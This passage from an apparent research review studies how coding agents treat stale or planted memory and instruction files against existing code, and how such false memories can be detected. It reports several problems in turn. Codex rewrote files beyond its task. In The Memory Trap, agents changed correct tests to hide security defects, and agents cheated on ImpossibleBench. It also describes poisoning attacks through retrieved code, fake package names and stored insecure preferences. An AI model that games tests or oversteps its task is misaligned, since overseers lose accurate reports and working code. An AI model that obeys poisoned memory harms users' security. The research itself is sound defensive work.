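Claude Code mentioned the contradiction between the stored instruction and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the instruction anyway. In one reply it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault. Codex mentioned the contradiction in only 2 of 80 runs. In 60 runs it followed the instruction without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote the existing code to match the instruction.

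Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the developer had asked only for a new feature. When Xu and Wu restored the project's original test files and ran them, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants, but the code used an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column`. Codex replaced the enumeration, so the original tests could no longer import it.

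### How models rank what they read

Xu and Wu attribute agents' choice to follow the stored instruction to how the instruction and the code reach the model. Each message in the context has a role, a label showing whether it came from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message and adds a statement before it that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, inside a tag that marks it as instructions. The code reaches the model as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file.

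Model developers train models to treat these roles differently. Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of roles that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user and tool, where "developer" means whoever built the application on top of the model. Tool output comes last because an agent may open a web page that contains an attacker's instructions, and the ranking is meant to stop the model from following them.

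Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible response and narrows the set one role at a time, from the highest rank to the lowest:

$$F_k = F_{k-1} \cap A_k \ \text{ when the two sets overlap}, \qquad F_k = F_{k-1} \ \text{ when they do not}.$$

Here $F_{k-1}$ is the set of responses that the higher roles still allow, and $A_k$ is the set that role $k$ accepts. If the two sets overlap, only the responses in both remain allowed. Otherwise, the model ignores the instructions from role $k$.

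Suppose the instruction file contains the line "Use `print()` for progress messages". The line arrives in a user message and rules out programs that don't use `print`. The agent then opens a module full of calls to `logging`. If those calls counted as an instruction to use `logging`, the model would ignore them because they conflict with the line in the file and tool output ranks below user messages.

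But a line of ordinary code isn't an instruction to the agent. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates the instruction part of a message, which calls for some behaviour, from the data part, which the model uses without acting on it. Tool output is usually all data. On this reading, the existing module doesn't restrict the response, so $A_k$ contains every program and nothing in the module conflicts with the line about `print`.

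In Xu and Wu's account, the model follows the file because training taught it to rank the code lower. Another possible explanation is that the file contains the only instruction on the subject, in which case a model with no training in the hierarchy might also follow it.

The ranking alone may not be enough to produce such uniform results. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that leading models often violate it. Before they intervened, some of the models they tested met the higher-ranked requirement less than 18% of the time when two roles conflicted. The tests used two opposing instructions and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, and their results don't show how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol.

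### What one added sentence shows

If agents follow the file over the code because the file is an instruction, another instruction should be able to reverse this. Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a developer's projects. The sentence instructs the agent to follow the existing code's conventions when code and documentation disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

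| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 83.6 to 90.9). The agents could evidently see and copy the code's conventions all along. Xu and Wu call the result consistent with their explanation, but it does not confirm it. The result shows that agents obey a further instruction about which source to prefer, which they would do whether or not training had taught them to rank tool output below the file.

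The added sentence didn't change any priorities, either. Both harnesses put the user-level file and the project file into the same user message, and the code still arrived as tool output. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels of priority, which they tie to message roles. Two lines in one message have the same role, so the hierarchy doesn't rank one above the other. The agents probably followed the added sentence because it directly addresses conflicts between documentation and code.

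It also contains two instructions, one about precedence and one to list inconsistencies. Claude Code already noticed nearly every conflict, so the instruction about precedence must have caused most of the change in its behavior. Codex had rarely mentioned a conflict, so the request to list inconsistencies may have led it to look for them. Xu and Wu didn't test a version that asked only for the list, which would show how much that request contributes.

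Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, come closer to separating the possible causes. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and gpt-6-sol in Codex to add an endpoint (an address that other programs can call) to a small web service. They tested two design choices where all six existing endpoints worked one way and the researchers wanted the new one to work the other way. For example, the existing endpoints returned an identifier as a number, and the researchers wanted the new one to return it as text. Hidden tests accepted either option.

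With no guidance, all 60 runs followed the existing code, so agents don't disregard code merely because a tool delivered it. When the task contained a written rule that explicitly took precedence over the existing code, 59 of 60 runs followed the rule and passed the tests. When the task instead contained a code snippet showing the desired form, 38 of 60 runs followed the snippet and passed. Sonnet did not follow the snippet for text identifiers in any of 15 attempts.

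The rule and the snippet were both part of the user's request, so a difference in rank can't explain why the rule worked better. The form of the guidance must matter too. Unlike the snippet, the rule was a written instruction and stated its own priority, but the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. In a separate comparison, agents followed the rule in all 60 runs when it was in the task and in all 60 when it was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

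In both studies, when a written statement said which source took priority, agents tended to follow that source. The statement favoured the rule in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues and the code in Xu and Wu's. Agents also followed stale lines in Xu and Wu's files when the files contained no such statement, although Claude Code introduces the file with a similar statement in its favour. That introduction can't be essential, because Codex has no equivalent and followed the file even more often.

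Xu and Wu also cite *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the ranking operates in coding agents. In a pilot of 916 runs with nine older models, project files tied with system prompts and user requests when instructions conflicted, and all three came ahead of tool descriptions. But a tool description explains what a tool does and is different from the text that the tool returns. The pilot didn't test conflicts between a project file and code that the agent had read.

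Researchers could test this directly by swapping the channels, pasting the existing code into the user's request and putting the outdated rule in a document that the agent has to open with a tool. If agents follow the higher-ranked channel, they should then follow the code. If they follow the rule because it is the only instruction, they should still follow it.

In the 39 trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, the agents followed STYLE.md instead of the code every time, even though the two probably had the same rank. Harnesses don't normally load a file with that name automatically, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, as they would a code file. This is only weak evidence that agents follow stored instructions that don't outrank the code, because in at least one version of the project the tasks included an instruction to reread the standard. A user who points an agent to a document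 gives that document some of the user's own authority.

### Money and configuration

Both agents mostly followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. In the other two, money and configuration, Claude Code followed it less than half the time. Claude Code made 22 or 24 choices of each kind, so these two account for at least 24 of the 49 times it departed from the file.

Xu and Wu don't explain the exceptions. Claude may strongly tend towards one option on these subjects, such as keeping money in whole cents. Each kind appeared in both directions, so always choosing the same option would match the file in about half the cases, or slightly fewer if the projects divided unevenly. Huang and colleagues' main *Harness-IF* test offers some support, since all 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual behaviour. But the gap was only 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, far too small to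 explain these exceptions on its own, and an AI judge helped to score most of those results.

These two conventions affect how new code works with old code, which may matter more. A new module can use `print` while the others use `logging` without breaking anything. But if existing functions return amounts in cents and a new one treats them as dollars, the totals will be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A new feature also has to look for its settings where the project stores them. Claude Code may have followed the code in such cases because the feature wouldn't otherwise work. Nobody has tested this, and it can't be a general rule, since the agents in the 39 trials divided money into fractions whenever the standard required it.

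### Is following the file a mistake?

In experiments by Xu and Wu and by Zhu and colleagues, a written rule requires something that no existing module does, and the agent writes new code that follows the rule. Xu and Wu count this as a failure, while Zhu and colleagues count almost the same behaviour as a success, because the two groups had decided that the imaginary team wanted different things.

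Following the stored instruction is arguably a mistake. A line such as "Use `print()` for progress messages" is worded as a command, but in an old file it may only record what the code did at the time. When every module uses `logging`, a careful new colleague would suspect that the line was out of date, or at least ask. An agent that follows the line also leaves the project with two conventions, and the next agent will read the same line and add more code that doesn't match.

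But teams also write rules because they want to change their code, and they then depend on agents to follow the rule rather than the existing code. At least 18% of the import rules that Ghimire and Damian checked contradicted the code from the start. A team moving from `print` to `logging` would naturally state the new rule first and update the old modules later, so an agent that copied the old modules would undo the team's decision. In four open-source projects, Zhu and colleagues found that none of 120 runs adopted a new response format on their own, but 117 of 120 adopted it and passed the tests when the instruction file required it.

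The agent often can't tell which situation it is in, because the conflict between file and code looks the same in both. The project's history might help, since it shows whether the instruction or the code changed more recently. If the history doesn't settle it and there is nobody to ask, as in Xu and Wu's unattended runs, it is reasonable to follow the explicit instruction and report the conflict, as Claude Code did. Codex's rewrites are harder to defend in either situation, because a request for one feature doesn't authorise changes to nine other files.

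The added sentence can do harm for the same reason. In all 40 projects the file was the outdated source, so following the code was always right. In a project where the file states a deliberate change, the sentence would make agents more likely to choose wrongly. If it affected agents equally strongly there, it would do more good than harm only if at least about half of all conflicts between the file and the code came from outdated lines, and nobody has measured that share.

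### Function names and notes the agent opens itself

The stale note about `validate_token()` is a description. Xu and Wu argue that current training treats both descriptions and rules as instructions. But the files in their experiment contained conventions for the agent to follow, not incorrect names or locations, so the experiment doesn't show how agents handle a false description.

The instruction hierarchy doesn't resolve this conflict either, because it ranks conflicting instructions, and the note and the code conflict about a fact. A model could treat both as data and rely on the code, which is more direct evidence. But Claude Code loads the note under an instruction to follow the whole file exactly, so the model may treat the note as an order to call the function.

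A false fact can also cause an error that an outdated convention can't, such as the import error in variant A. Variant B has no such error, and there the wording of the note could matter. If the note were worded as a rule to always use `validate_token()`, the conventions experiments suggest that an agent might read the function, notice the missing expiry check, and call it anyway. The agent might mention the problem in its final reply, but that would help only if someone read it.

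Xu and Wu switched off Claude Code's automatic memory, so their results cover instruction files but not notes that the agent wrote for itself. Some of those notes are in separate files that the agent has to open, so they reach the model as tool output, like the code. Such notes should lose their advantage over the code if rank is the cause, but keep it if agents follow a note because it gives an instruction and the code doesn't.

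Many documents of this kind would never reach the model. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents opened a project's policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs where nobody had pointed them to it. It also reports that agents follow instructions to do extra work, such as running checks, more readily than instructions that would undo their work. Most conventions only affect how an agent writes code it would write anyway, which may make them unusually easy to follow.

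Saving an attacker's text to memory can raise its priority. A false statement on a web page reaches the model as tool output, which ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy. If the agent saves the statement, a harness such as Hermes puts it in the system prompt of the next session, which ranks highest. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly would then prioritize the attacker's statement over the user's request, because the message's role no longer reflects where the text came from.

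## Can a false memory do harm that the tests do not catch?

An agent that writes the invoice page from the stale note will probably run the project's tests when it finishes. A functional test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Any test that loads the page catches the missing name in variant A, but only a test with an expired token catches the missing check in variant B. Tests often create a token moments before using it, so it won't have expired unless a developer thought to test that case.

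Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which the wrong code and the right code behave differently, and $T$ the set of inputs in the tests. The tests can catch the error only if

$$T \cap B \neq \varnothing.$$

If a function name doesn't exist, $B$ contains every input that reaches the call, so almost any test will catch the error. If the code leaves out a safety check, $B$ contains only the inputs that the check would have refused, which rarely come up in ordinary use. A wrong constant can be just as hard to catch. If a note gives the lifetime of a token as 24 hours but the real lifetime is one hour, a page built on that note will still correctly accept a fresh token and refuse a month-old one, so a test will expose the error only if it uses a token between 1 and 24 hours old.

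The agent can write more tests, but if it takes the expected results from the same false note, they will confirm the mistake.

### Poisoned examples and manuals

Researchers first studied this kind of harm in *retrieval-augmented code generation*, where the harness retrieves code or documentation from a collection, much as it would from a searchable memory store. But the model answers only once and can't open the project or run anything.

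*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 12,053 functions from public projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The repaired versions formed the collection that was searched for examples. For each request, the researchers added the vulnerable function that best matched it, as an attacker who knew the request could do. The search program then retrieved one example for the prompt, and a judge model classified the new code as vulnerable or not.

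| Model | Vulnerable code, clean collection | Vulnerable code, one bad example added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 34% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% |

The bad example reached the prompt for only 38% of requests. If it had no effect on the other requests, it raised the share of vulnerable code by 42 to 50 percentage points in the ones it reached. The search step therefore seems to have limited the damage more than the models did.

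The figures are uncertain because the judge was right only 77–81% of the time in a manual check. When keyword search was used for retrieval instead, the bad example reached 5% of prompts, and the share of vulnerable code rose by 3 to 6 points. Even if every one of those prompts had switched from producing safe code to vulnerable code, the share would have risen by only about 5 points, so part of the rise is probably noise.

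Lin and colleagues also found that the new code resembled the repaired function about as closely with the bad example as without it (for GPT-4o, 0.75 on a scale up to 1 in both cases). They take this to mean that the code still worked. But they ran no functional tests, and removing one safety check barely changes a function's text.

An existing vulnerable function may not do exactly what the user asks for. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) therefore made vulnerable examples to fit each request. They started from a safe function, kept its name, inputs and purpose, and changed only the step that made it safe. In a function for downloading log files, they replaced the check that keeps users inside the log folder with a step that removes extra spaces. In another, they replaced a write that stays within a buffer (a fixed block of memory) with one that can run past its end.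 A test that downloads an ordinary log file or writes a short message would pass with either version.

They also added a false comment that the code handles the danger, and the same prompt contains the code that disproves it.

The search program put three examples in each prompt, and each of these 85 examples was among the three chosen. The three models, with 9 to 16 billion parameters, wrote code with the intended weakness for 80–93% of requests, and for 40–71% when a defence added security advice to the prompt. These rates overstate the examples' effect because they include any code that would have had the weakness anyway. Here too, a judge model assessed the code, and nobody ran functional tests.

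*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) poisoned manuals instead of examples. The altered manuals recommended a library with a plausible but misleading name, such as a supposedly safer edition of a popular one. An attack succeeded if the model's code imported that library. For a fake variant of the plotting library matplotlib, the success rate was 68% with GPT-4o-mini, 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10% with GPT-4o. Across all libraries and commercial models, success rates ranged from 0% to 96%. Names that suggested a safe or newer version generally worked better than misspellings, which the models tended to correct.

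The code from such a manual names a module that doesn't exist on the developer's computer, so it fails at once, as in variant A. The error message reports a missing module, and the usual fix is to install it. If the attacker has uploaded a package under that name, the developer installs the attacker's code. If the package also does what the real library does, the tests pass. Ye and colleagues assume that a developer would install the package, but they didn't test this. An agent that can install packages could do the same. The error therefore helps only if it leads to a search for the right name.

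### Stored preferences in chat assistants

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *MemDev-Bench*, ran both functional and security tests in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*. They studied ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok as chat assistants that remember things about their users. For each of 194 programming tasks, they took a known insecure solution, identified the choice that made it insecure, and had the assistant remember, as a rule rather than a description, that the user prefers this choice because it makes debugging easier.

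One false memory is a preference for picking user session IDs at random from 1 to 100. A functional test that only checks whether a session gets an ID would pass. A test that creates two sessions and checks that their IDs differ would also pass 99% of the time, but an attacker could guess any ID within 100 attempts.

Each assistant solved every task three times with the memory and three times without it. The table shows the changes on the 100 Python tasks, in percentage points.

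| Assistant | Tasks that passed the functional tests | Tasks with vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +4.1 | +13.8 |
| Gemini | +3.3 | +11.3 |
| Qwen | −7.0 | +2.7 |
| Grok | −3.8 | +4.7 |

A team that looked only at functional tests would have concluded that the memory helped ChatGPT and Gemini. The stored preference came from a solution to the same task, so it may have given the assistant a useful hint. In the other four languages, vulnerable code sometimes increased much more, by up to 50.3 points.

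Chen and colleagues also put the same preference into the user's request or the system prompt and recorded how often the assistant mentioned it.

| Location of the preference | ChatGPT: rise in vulnerable code | ChatGPT: mentioned it | Gemini: rise in vulnerable code | Gemini: mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 11.0 points | 2.3% | 15.3 points | 10.3% |
| User's request | 8.3 points | 56.3% | 7.0 points | 57.3% |
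| System prompt | 7.4 points | 15.3% | 8.0 points | 28.7% |

The assistants mentioned the preference least when the user was least likely to be thinking of it. Warnings followed a similar pattern, with ChatGPT adding a security warning to 27.6% of its vulnerable answers when the preference was in memory and to 67.4% when it was in the request. The system prompt tests used the API instead of the web product, so other differences between the two may have affected the results.

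Storing harmless memories as well didn't weaken the effect of the insecure one. With 14 ordinary preferences stored alongside it, ChatGPT's rate of vulnerable code stayed at about 73%, compared with 59.5% without any memory.

The experiment is close to a worst case, because each memory specified the choice that would make its task insecure. The ChatGPT and Gemini tests also date from mid-2025 and used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen and Grok, tested in 2026, were less affected on Python, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to their age.

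### A project file that argues against checks

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* tested whether a planted instruction file would lead an agent to write vulnerable code even when the agent could see how the rest of the project handles bad input. The study used 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which the agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. There were three tasks for each of 12 classes of weakness, such as reading beyond the end of a buffer.

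For each class, the researchers wrote a file that presents removing defensive checks as good engineering. It contains no vulnerable code and doesn't mention security. It mainly argues that only the part of the program that admits data is responsible for checking it, so internal code should trust what it receives. This is partly a rule and partly a description of the project. If no other part of the project checks the data, the description is false, and an agent could find that out by reading the code that calls the function.

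Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task once without the file, once with a mild version of it and once with a forceful version. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to have crashed the original program. It counted as functionally plausible if it passed the unit tests that the project's own fix passes.

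The share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. Among 204 pairs of completions with and without a file, 30 differed in security. The completion with the file was the secure one in 15 of those 30 pairs, which is the split expected by chance.

This is surprising, since agents follow outdated coding conventions in such files most of the time. Models may be less likely to drop safety checks than to switch between `print` and `logging`. The study could also have missed a real effect. With one attempt at each of the 36 tasks, the researchers couldn't distinguish a change of fewer than six tasks (17 percentage points) from chance. The rise that Chen and colleagues found for ChatGPT on Python would have been too small to detect.

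The functional tests revealed little about security. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of completions were functionally plausible, but about one pair in seven differed in security.

The agents' own accounts were no more reliable. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out checks because of an instruction in the file, and warned that malformed input could still cause a failure. OpenCode, running Qwen or DeepSeek, rarely named the file in its final messages but did so much more often in its *reasoning*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

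In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the attack in its final message in only four of them. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code. Compared with the same task without a file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of the 18 sessions and from insecure to secure in two. In one of the three, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file and still wrote insecure code. That failure may be unrelated to the file, since the agents also wrote insecure code without one.

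### Does access to the repository help?

The measured effect is large when a model gives a single answer from retrieved text, but there was no detectable effect in the one study of agents that could read and run the project.

| Study | Stored content | Access to the project | How it judged security | Effect on vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Existing vulnerable function | No | Judge model | Up 16 to 19 points |
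| Gadey and colleagues | Tailored vulnerable function with a false comment | No | Judge model | Present in 80–93% of answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Preference for one insecure choice | No | Security tests | Up 2.7 to 50.3 points |
| *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* | General argument against checks | Yes | Crashing input | No consistent change |

Access to the repository could explain the difference, because an agent can see that neighbouring functions check their input, or that nothing upstream does. But the stored content differs too. A model can copy a vulnerable function or follow a preference for one specific insecure choice, whereas a general argument leaves it to work out which check to omit. The agents also used newer models than most of the earlier work. None of these studies tested one model with the same false note both with and without access to the project.

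The poisoned example closest to variant B is a function with one check removed but the same name and purpose. An agent that finds such a function in the project may treat it as evidence. Running it with a fresh token would even make the note look correct.

### When the agent changes the test

A test for expired tokens would catch the mistake in variant B, unless the agent changed the test. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that notes from legitimate work can lead agents to change tests. Their study involves no attacker, unlike Cisco's similarly named demonstration.

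The agent first worked on small repair jobs in which the code was correct and the test was out of date. It couldn't edit the code, and the project's history showed that the code's behaviour had been changed on purpose, so updating the test was the right repair. Over ten such jobs, the agent kept its own note, in which it often recorded a procedure: the code is frozen, so when a test conflicts with it, update the test.

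The situation was reversed in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the code that the agent couldn't edit contained a broken safeguard, such as an access or expiry check. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often the test no longer detected the defect after the agent had finished.

In 27 of the cases, the defect weakened access control, sessions, encryption or network rules. With their notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 hid the defect in 77–80% of attempts at these cases, compared with at most 15% without memory. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. Across five Claude models, agents hid this defect in 33 of 60 attempts with notes and in none of 15 without memory.

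In 79% of the altered tests, the agent kept the same call and changed the expected result to match the faulty output. In another 20%, it changed the input so that the defect no longer showed, which in the earlier notation moves $T$ out of $B$. Agents rarely made more conspicuous changes, such as deleting a test. When the expected result has been changed to match the faulty output, fixing the defect makes the test fail. For example, if an agent rewrote the expired-token test to expect that the page lets the user in, the test would fail once a developer fixed the page.

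The procedure was right for the jobs that produced it, and the harm came from applying it elsewhere. Let $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the lesson of the original work $H$ is right, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ claims to cover. The note is too broad when

$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, when it covers a situation in which the lesson is wrong. An agent can also apply a carefully limited note too widely when it reads it. To compare the two, Liang and colleagues gave some agents the full transcript of the earlier work, which keeps every condition, instead of the note.

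| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | Higher than with the transcript |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | Higher than with the transcript |

Each figure is the percentage of attempts, across all 50 cases, in which the agent hid the defect. For Sonnet 5, nearly all the harm came from turning the work into a note. This is consistent with the note having dropped the condition that made the repair right, although a short rule may also be easier to follow than a long transcript. Sonnet 4.6 overgeneralised even from the transcript. Even after one job instead of ten, Sonnet 4.6 hid the defect in 52.0% of attempts and Sonnet 5 in 54.2%.

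The agents couldn't repair the code, so changing the test was the only way to make it pass. An agent that could edit the code might have fixed the safeguard instead, which would have lowered the rates.

The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with its notes. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model was more affected in both the Opus and Sonnet families. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose from 18% to 19%.

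## What makes agents catch a false memory, and at what cost?

Neither the project's tests nor the agent's final message reliably exposes a false memory, so several teams have built methods to check the memory itself before the agent acts on it. Each method compares the stored text with something different, so they can find different errors.

| Remedy | What it compares the memory with |
|---|---|
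| Anchors | The exact piece of code behind the claim |
| Version control | The project's record of changes |
| Validity periods | Newer memories about the same thing |
| Withholding | The current task, and how well similar memories worked before |
| Repair before an action | The current state of whatever the action depends on |
| Warnings | Nothing, unless the agent decides to look |

### Anchoring a claim to a piece of code

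An ordinary note may record where an agent checked a claim, but not what the code looked like at the time. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory store that keeps this missing information.

The store first identifies the relevant piece of code by the type of container, the container's path, and the item inside it, so a single function or table entry counts separately from the rest of its file. If the code refers to the item by another name, the store follows that name to the original definition, because otherwise a change to the original could go unnoticed.

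It then calculates a *digest* of the item's content, a short string that almost any edit will change, and saves it as the claim's anchor.

The claim has two labels: *evidence*, which records how well established it is (proven, partial or unknown), and *freshness*, which records whether the digest still matches. A model's own assertion counts as proven only after a program or a direct observation confirms it. If the content has changed, the store withholds the claim, however good the original evidence was.

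In a later session, the store recalculates the digests and returns one of three results. *Unaffected* means nothing behind the claim has changed. *Affected* means something has changed and the agent can read the new version. *Unprovable* means something has changed but the new version isn't available, so the agent can't determine whether the claim still holds. An unprovable result doesn't mean the existing code is wrong, and the project can keep the last verified version.

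For the login token, suppose an agent checked `validate_token()` while it still contained both checks. The digest here is invented.

```
Claim      validate_token() rejects forged tokens and expired tokens
Artifact   Python module | auth/tokens.py | validate_token
Digest     9c41e7
Evidence   proven
Freshness  fresh
```

In variant A, the team renamed the function, so the store finds nothing under the old name and reports the claim as affected. In variant B, the function keeps its name but no longer compares the expiry time. The store reports the claim as affected here too because the function's digest has changed, but a search for the name would have missed the change. If the team had edited a different function in `auth/tokens.py`, the claim would have stayed unaffected.

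The function also calls `check_signature()`. If that came from an outside company, which sent a new version without readable code, the claim would be unprovable. But the store can only notice this if the claim has a second anchor, on `check_signature()`. In simplified notation, the anchors are complete when

$$\text{reads}(v) \subseteq \text{anchors}(v),$$

where $\text{reads}(v)$ is everything that the behaviour $v$ depends on, and an anchor on a whole table covers its entries. If one item is missing from the right-hand side, it can change without any signal. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose working out the two sets independently and comparing them. Several agents in their experiment made this comparison without a prompt, and one found a shared function that no earlier session had anchored.

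Complete anchors would still miss some false notes. The original note claimed that *this project* checks tokens with `validate_token()`. If the team had added `verify_token()` and left the old function untouched, the digest would match even though the note was false. A matching digest also doesn't show that a note was true when it was written, and more than half of the real errors that Ghimire and Damian found in instruction files had never been true. A new comment inside the function could also change the digest and trigger an unnecessary check.

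### Anchored notes, prose notes and no notes

Hsu and colleagues tested a reduced version of this store in seven generated software projects, which they call worlds. Each had 96 small behaviours, written in both Python, as the reference, and TypeScript. The agent maintained the TypeScript version and could read the Python one but not run it. The researchers then supplied an updated reference with no history. About eighteen values had changed, two steps in one behaviour had been swapped, and three definitions were missing.

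Each agent was given 96 earlier claims that a TypeScript behaviour matched its reference, and had to sort them into unaffected, affected and unprovable. Some agents had anchored claims, some had prose notes on what an earlier session had checked and where, and some had no notes. Both sets of notes were complete and had been correct before the update, so the experiment is about stale memories, not planted ones.

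The score combines precision $P$, the share of the claims an agent flagged that really were affected or unprovable, with recall $R$, the share of such claims that it flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Each of the 42 sessions used a different combination of world, type of memory and model.

| Memory | Haiku 4.5, median score | Haiku 4.5, range | Sonnet 5, median score | Sonnet 5, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
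| Anchored claims | 1.000 | 0.364–1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 in every world |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.000–0.815 | 0.971 | 0.718–1.000 |
| No notes | 0.286 | 0.000–0.410 | 1.000 | 0.694–1.000 |

With Haiku, anchored claims beat both alternatives in all seven worlds (p = 0.0156 for each comparison). This is the smallest p-value the test can give for seven pairs, $2/2^7$. The researchers fixed the measure and the expected direction before the runs but chose the test afterward.

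Prose notes gave Haiku no detectable advantage over having no notes. It did better with them in three worlds, worse in two and equally well in two (p = 1.000). Seven worlds are too few to show that the two conditions are equivalent, but it makes sense that a list of things someone once verified would be little help in finding what has changed since.

The Sonnet result is inconclusive. Sonnet often got a perfect score without anchors, so its scores with anchored claims differed from those with prose notes in only four worlds, and from those with no notes in only three. That is too few for the test to reach the usual threshold for significance. Without anchors, Sonnet often rebuilt the missing baseline by comparing the new reference with the TypeScript project's own data file, which still held the old values. Haiku got a high score this way in only one of 14 sessions. Anchors may matter most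 for models that can't reliably rebuild the baseline.

The experiment also shows why the identity has to be tied to something smaller than a file. A check that flagged every behaviour using a changed file would have flagged about 88 of the 96, when only about 17 were affected, so about four out of five warnings would have been false alarms. Saha's system works at the file level, attaching a warning to a note whenever its file has changed, although the proportion of false alarms in an ordinary project could be quite different.

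Finding a stale claim was also much easier than repairing the code. With anchors, Haiku's median session fixed only 10% of the failing checks it could have fixed. In one world, it correctly identified all 17 stale claims and then rewrote the data file, after which the project went from passing 520 of 576 hidden checks to none. In another, the store listed exactly the stale claims, but Haiku wrongly dismissed most of them and reported fewer than a quarter. That was the only session with anchors that scored below 1.000.

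The wording of the task also affected scores. In an earlier round, agents had to identify which behaviours were affected by a change in "something they depend on", and many took this to include the whole file. After the researchers specified the values and logic that each behaviour uses, the median score with anchors rose from 0.67 to 1.000, with the same store and model.

Nobody knows how many tokens or how much time anchoring takes, because the session recording failed before the experiment ended. But the store has to hold a lot of detail. Hsu and colleagues describe a developer who built a similar index for one project, moving a game character to a newer engine. The index had 6,311 entries and 16,994 links between them, and a later audit found two mismatched sources and marked it as stale.

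### Binding memory to version control

Most software projects record every change in a version control system such as Git, so a harness can save the current commit with each note and later look up what has changed. It can regenerate notes that only describe the project, such as a map of its folders, from the latest commit. It can also keep a note out of the shared memory until the team merges the work it came from. This would have prevented the problem in GitHub's example of a convention saved from an abandoned branch.

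In an early round of the EA-Graph experiment, agents still had access to the version history, and in 19 of 24 sessions they compared the new reference with the previous commit. Hsu and colleagues report that the three memory conditions then gave much the same results, so they removed the history from later rounds. An agent that can see exactly which values changed may not need a special memory store. But some code arrives with no history, such as a library from an outside company or files that another program generated.

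These agents also had a reason to look, because their task was to deal with an update. An agent asked for an invoice page has no such reason. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents with a stale line in their instruction file rarely showed doubt about it before using it. The update task may also explain why agents consulted the anchored store in all 14 sessions where they had it.

This remedy needs little extra storage because the commits already exist, but a person or tool still has to link each changed line to the notes that depend on it. Version control also can't detect a note that leaves out a condition, like the earlier one that said `validate_token()` was enough but omitted that this held only for fresh tokens. The code behind that note was correct, so the team could have merged it without catching the false note.

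### Giving facts a validity period

A harness can also compare memories with one another. If the store contains "login tokens last one hour" and an agent adds "login tokens last 24 hours", the second should replace the first. But in a searchable database, the two sentences have almost the same embedding, so a question about token lifetimes will retrieve both.

A similarity score does not reliably show whether a new sentence repeats an old fact or updates it. Yadav (2026), in *Eliminating Stale-Fact Errors for AI Agents over Evolving Knowledge*, tested this with 98 pairs of sentences. The average similarity was 0.812 when the second sentence contradicted the first and 0.800 when it restated the first in different words. The contradictions scored slightly higher because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

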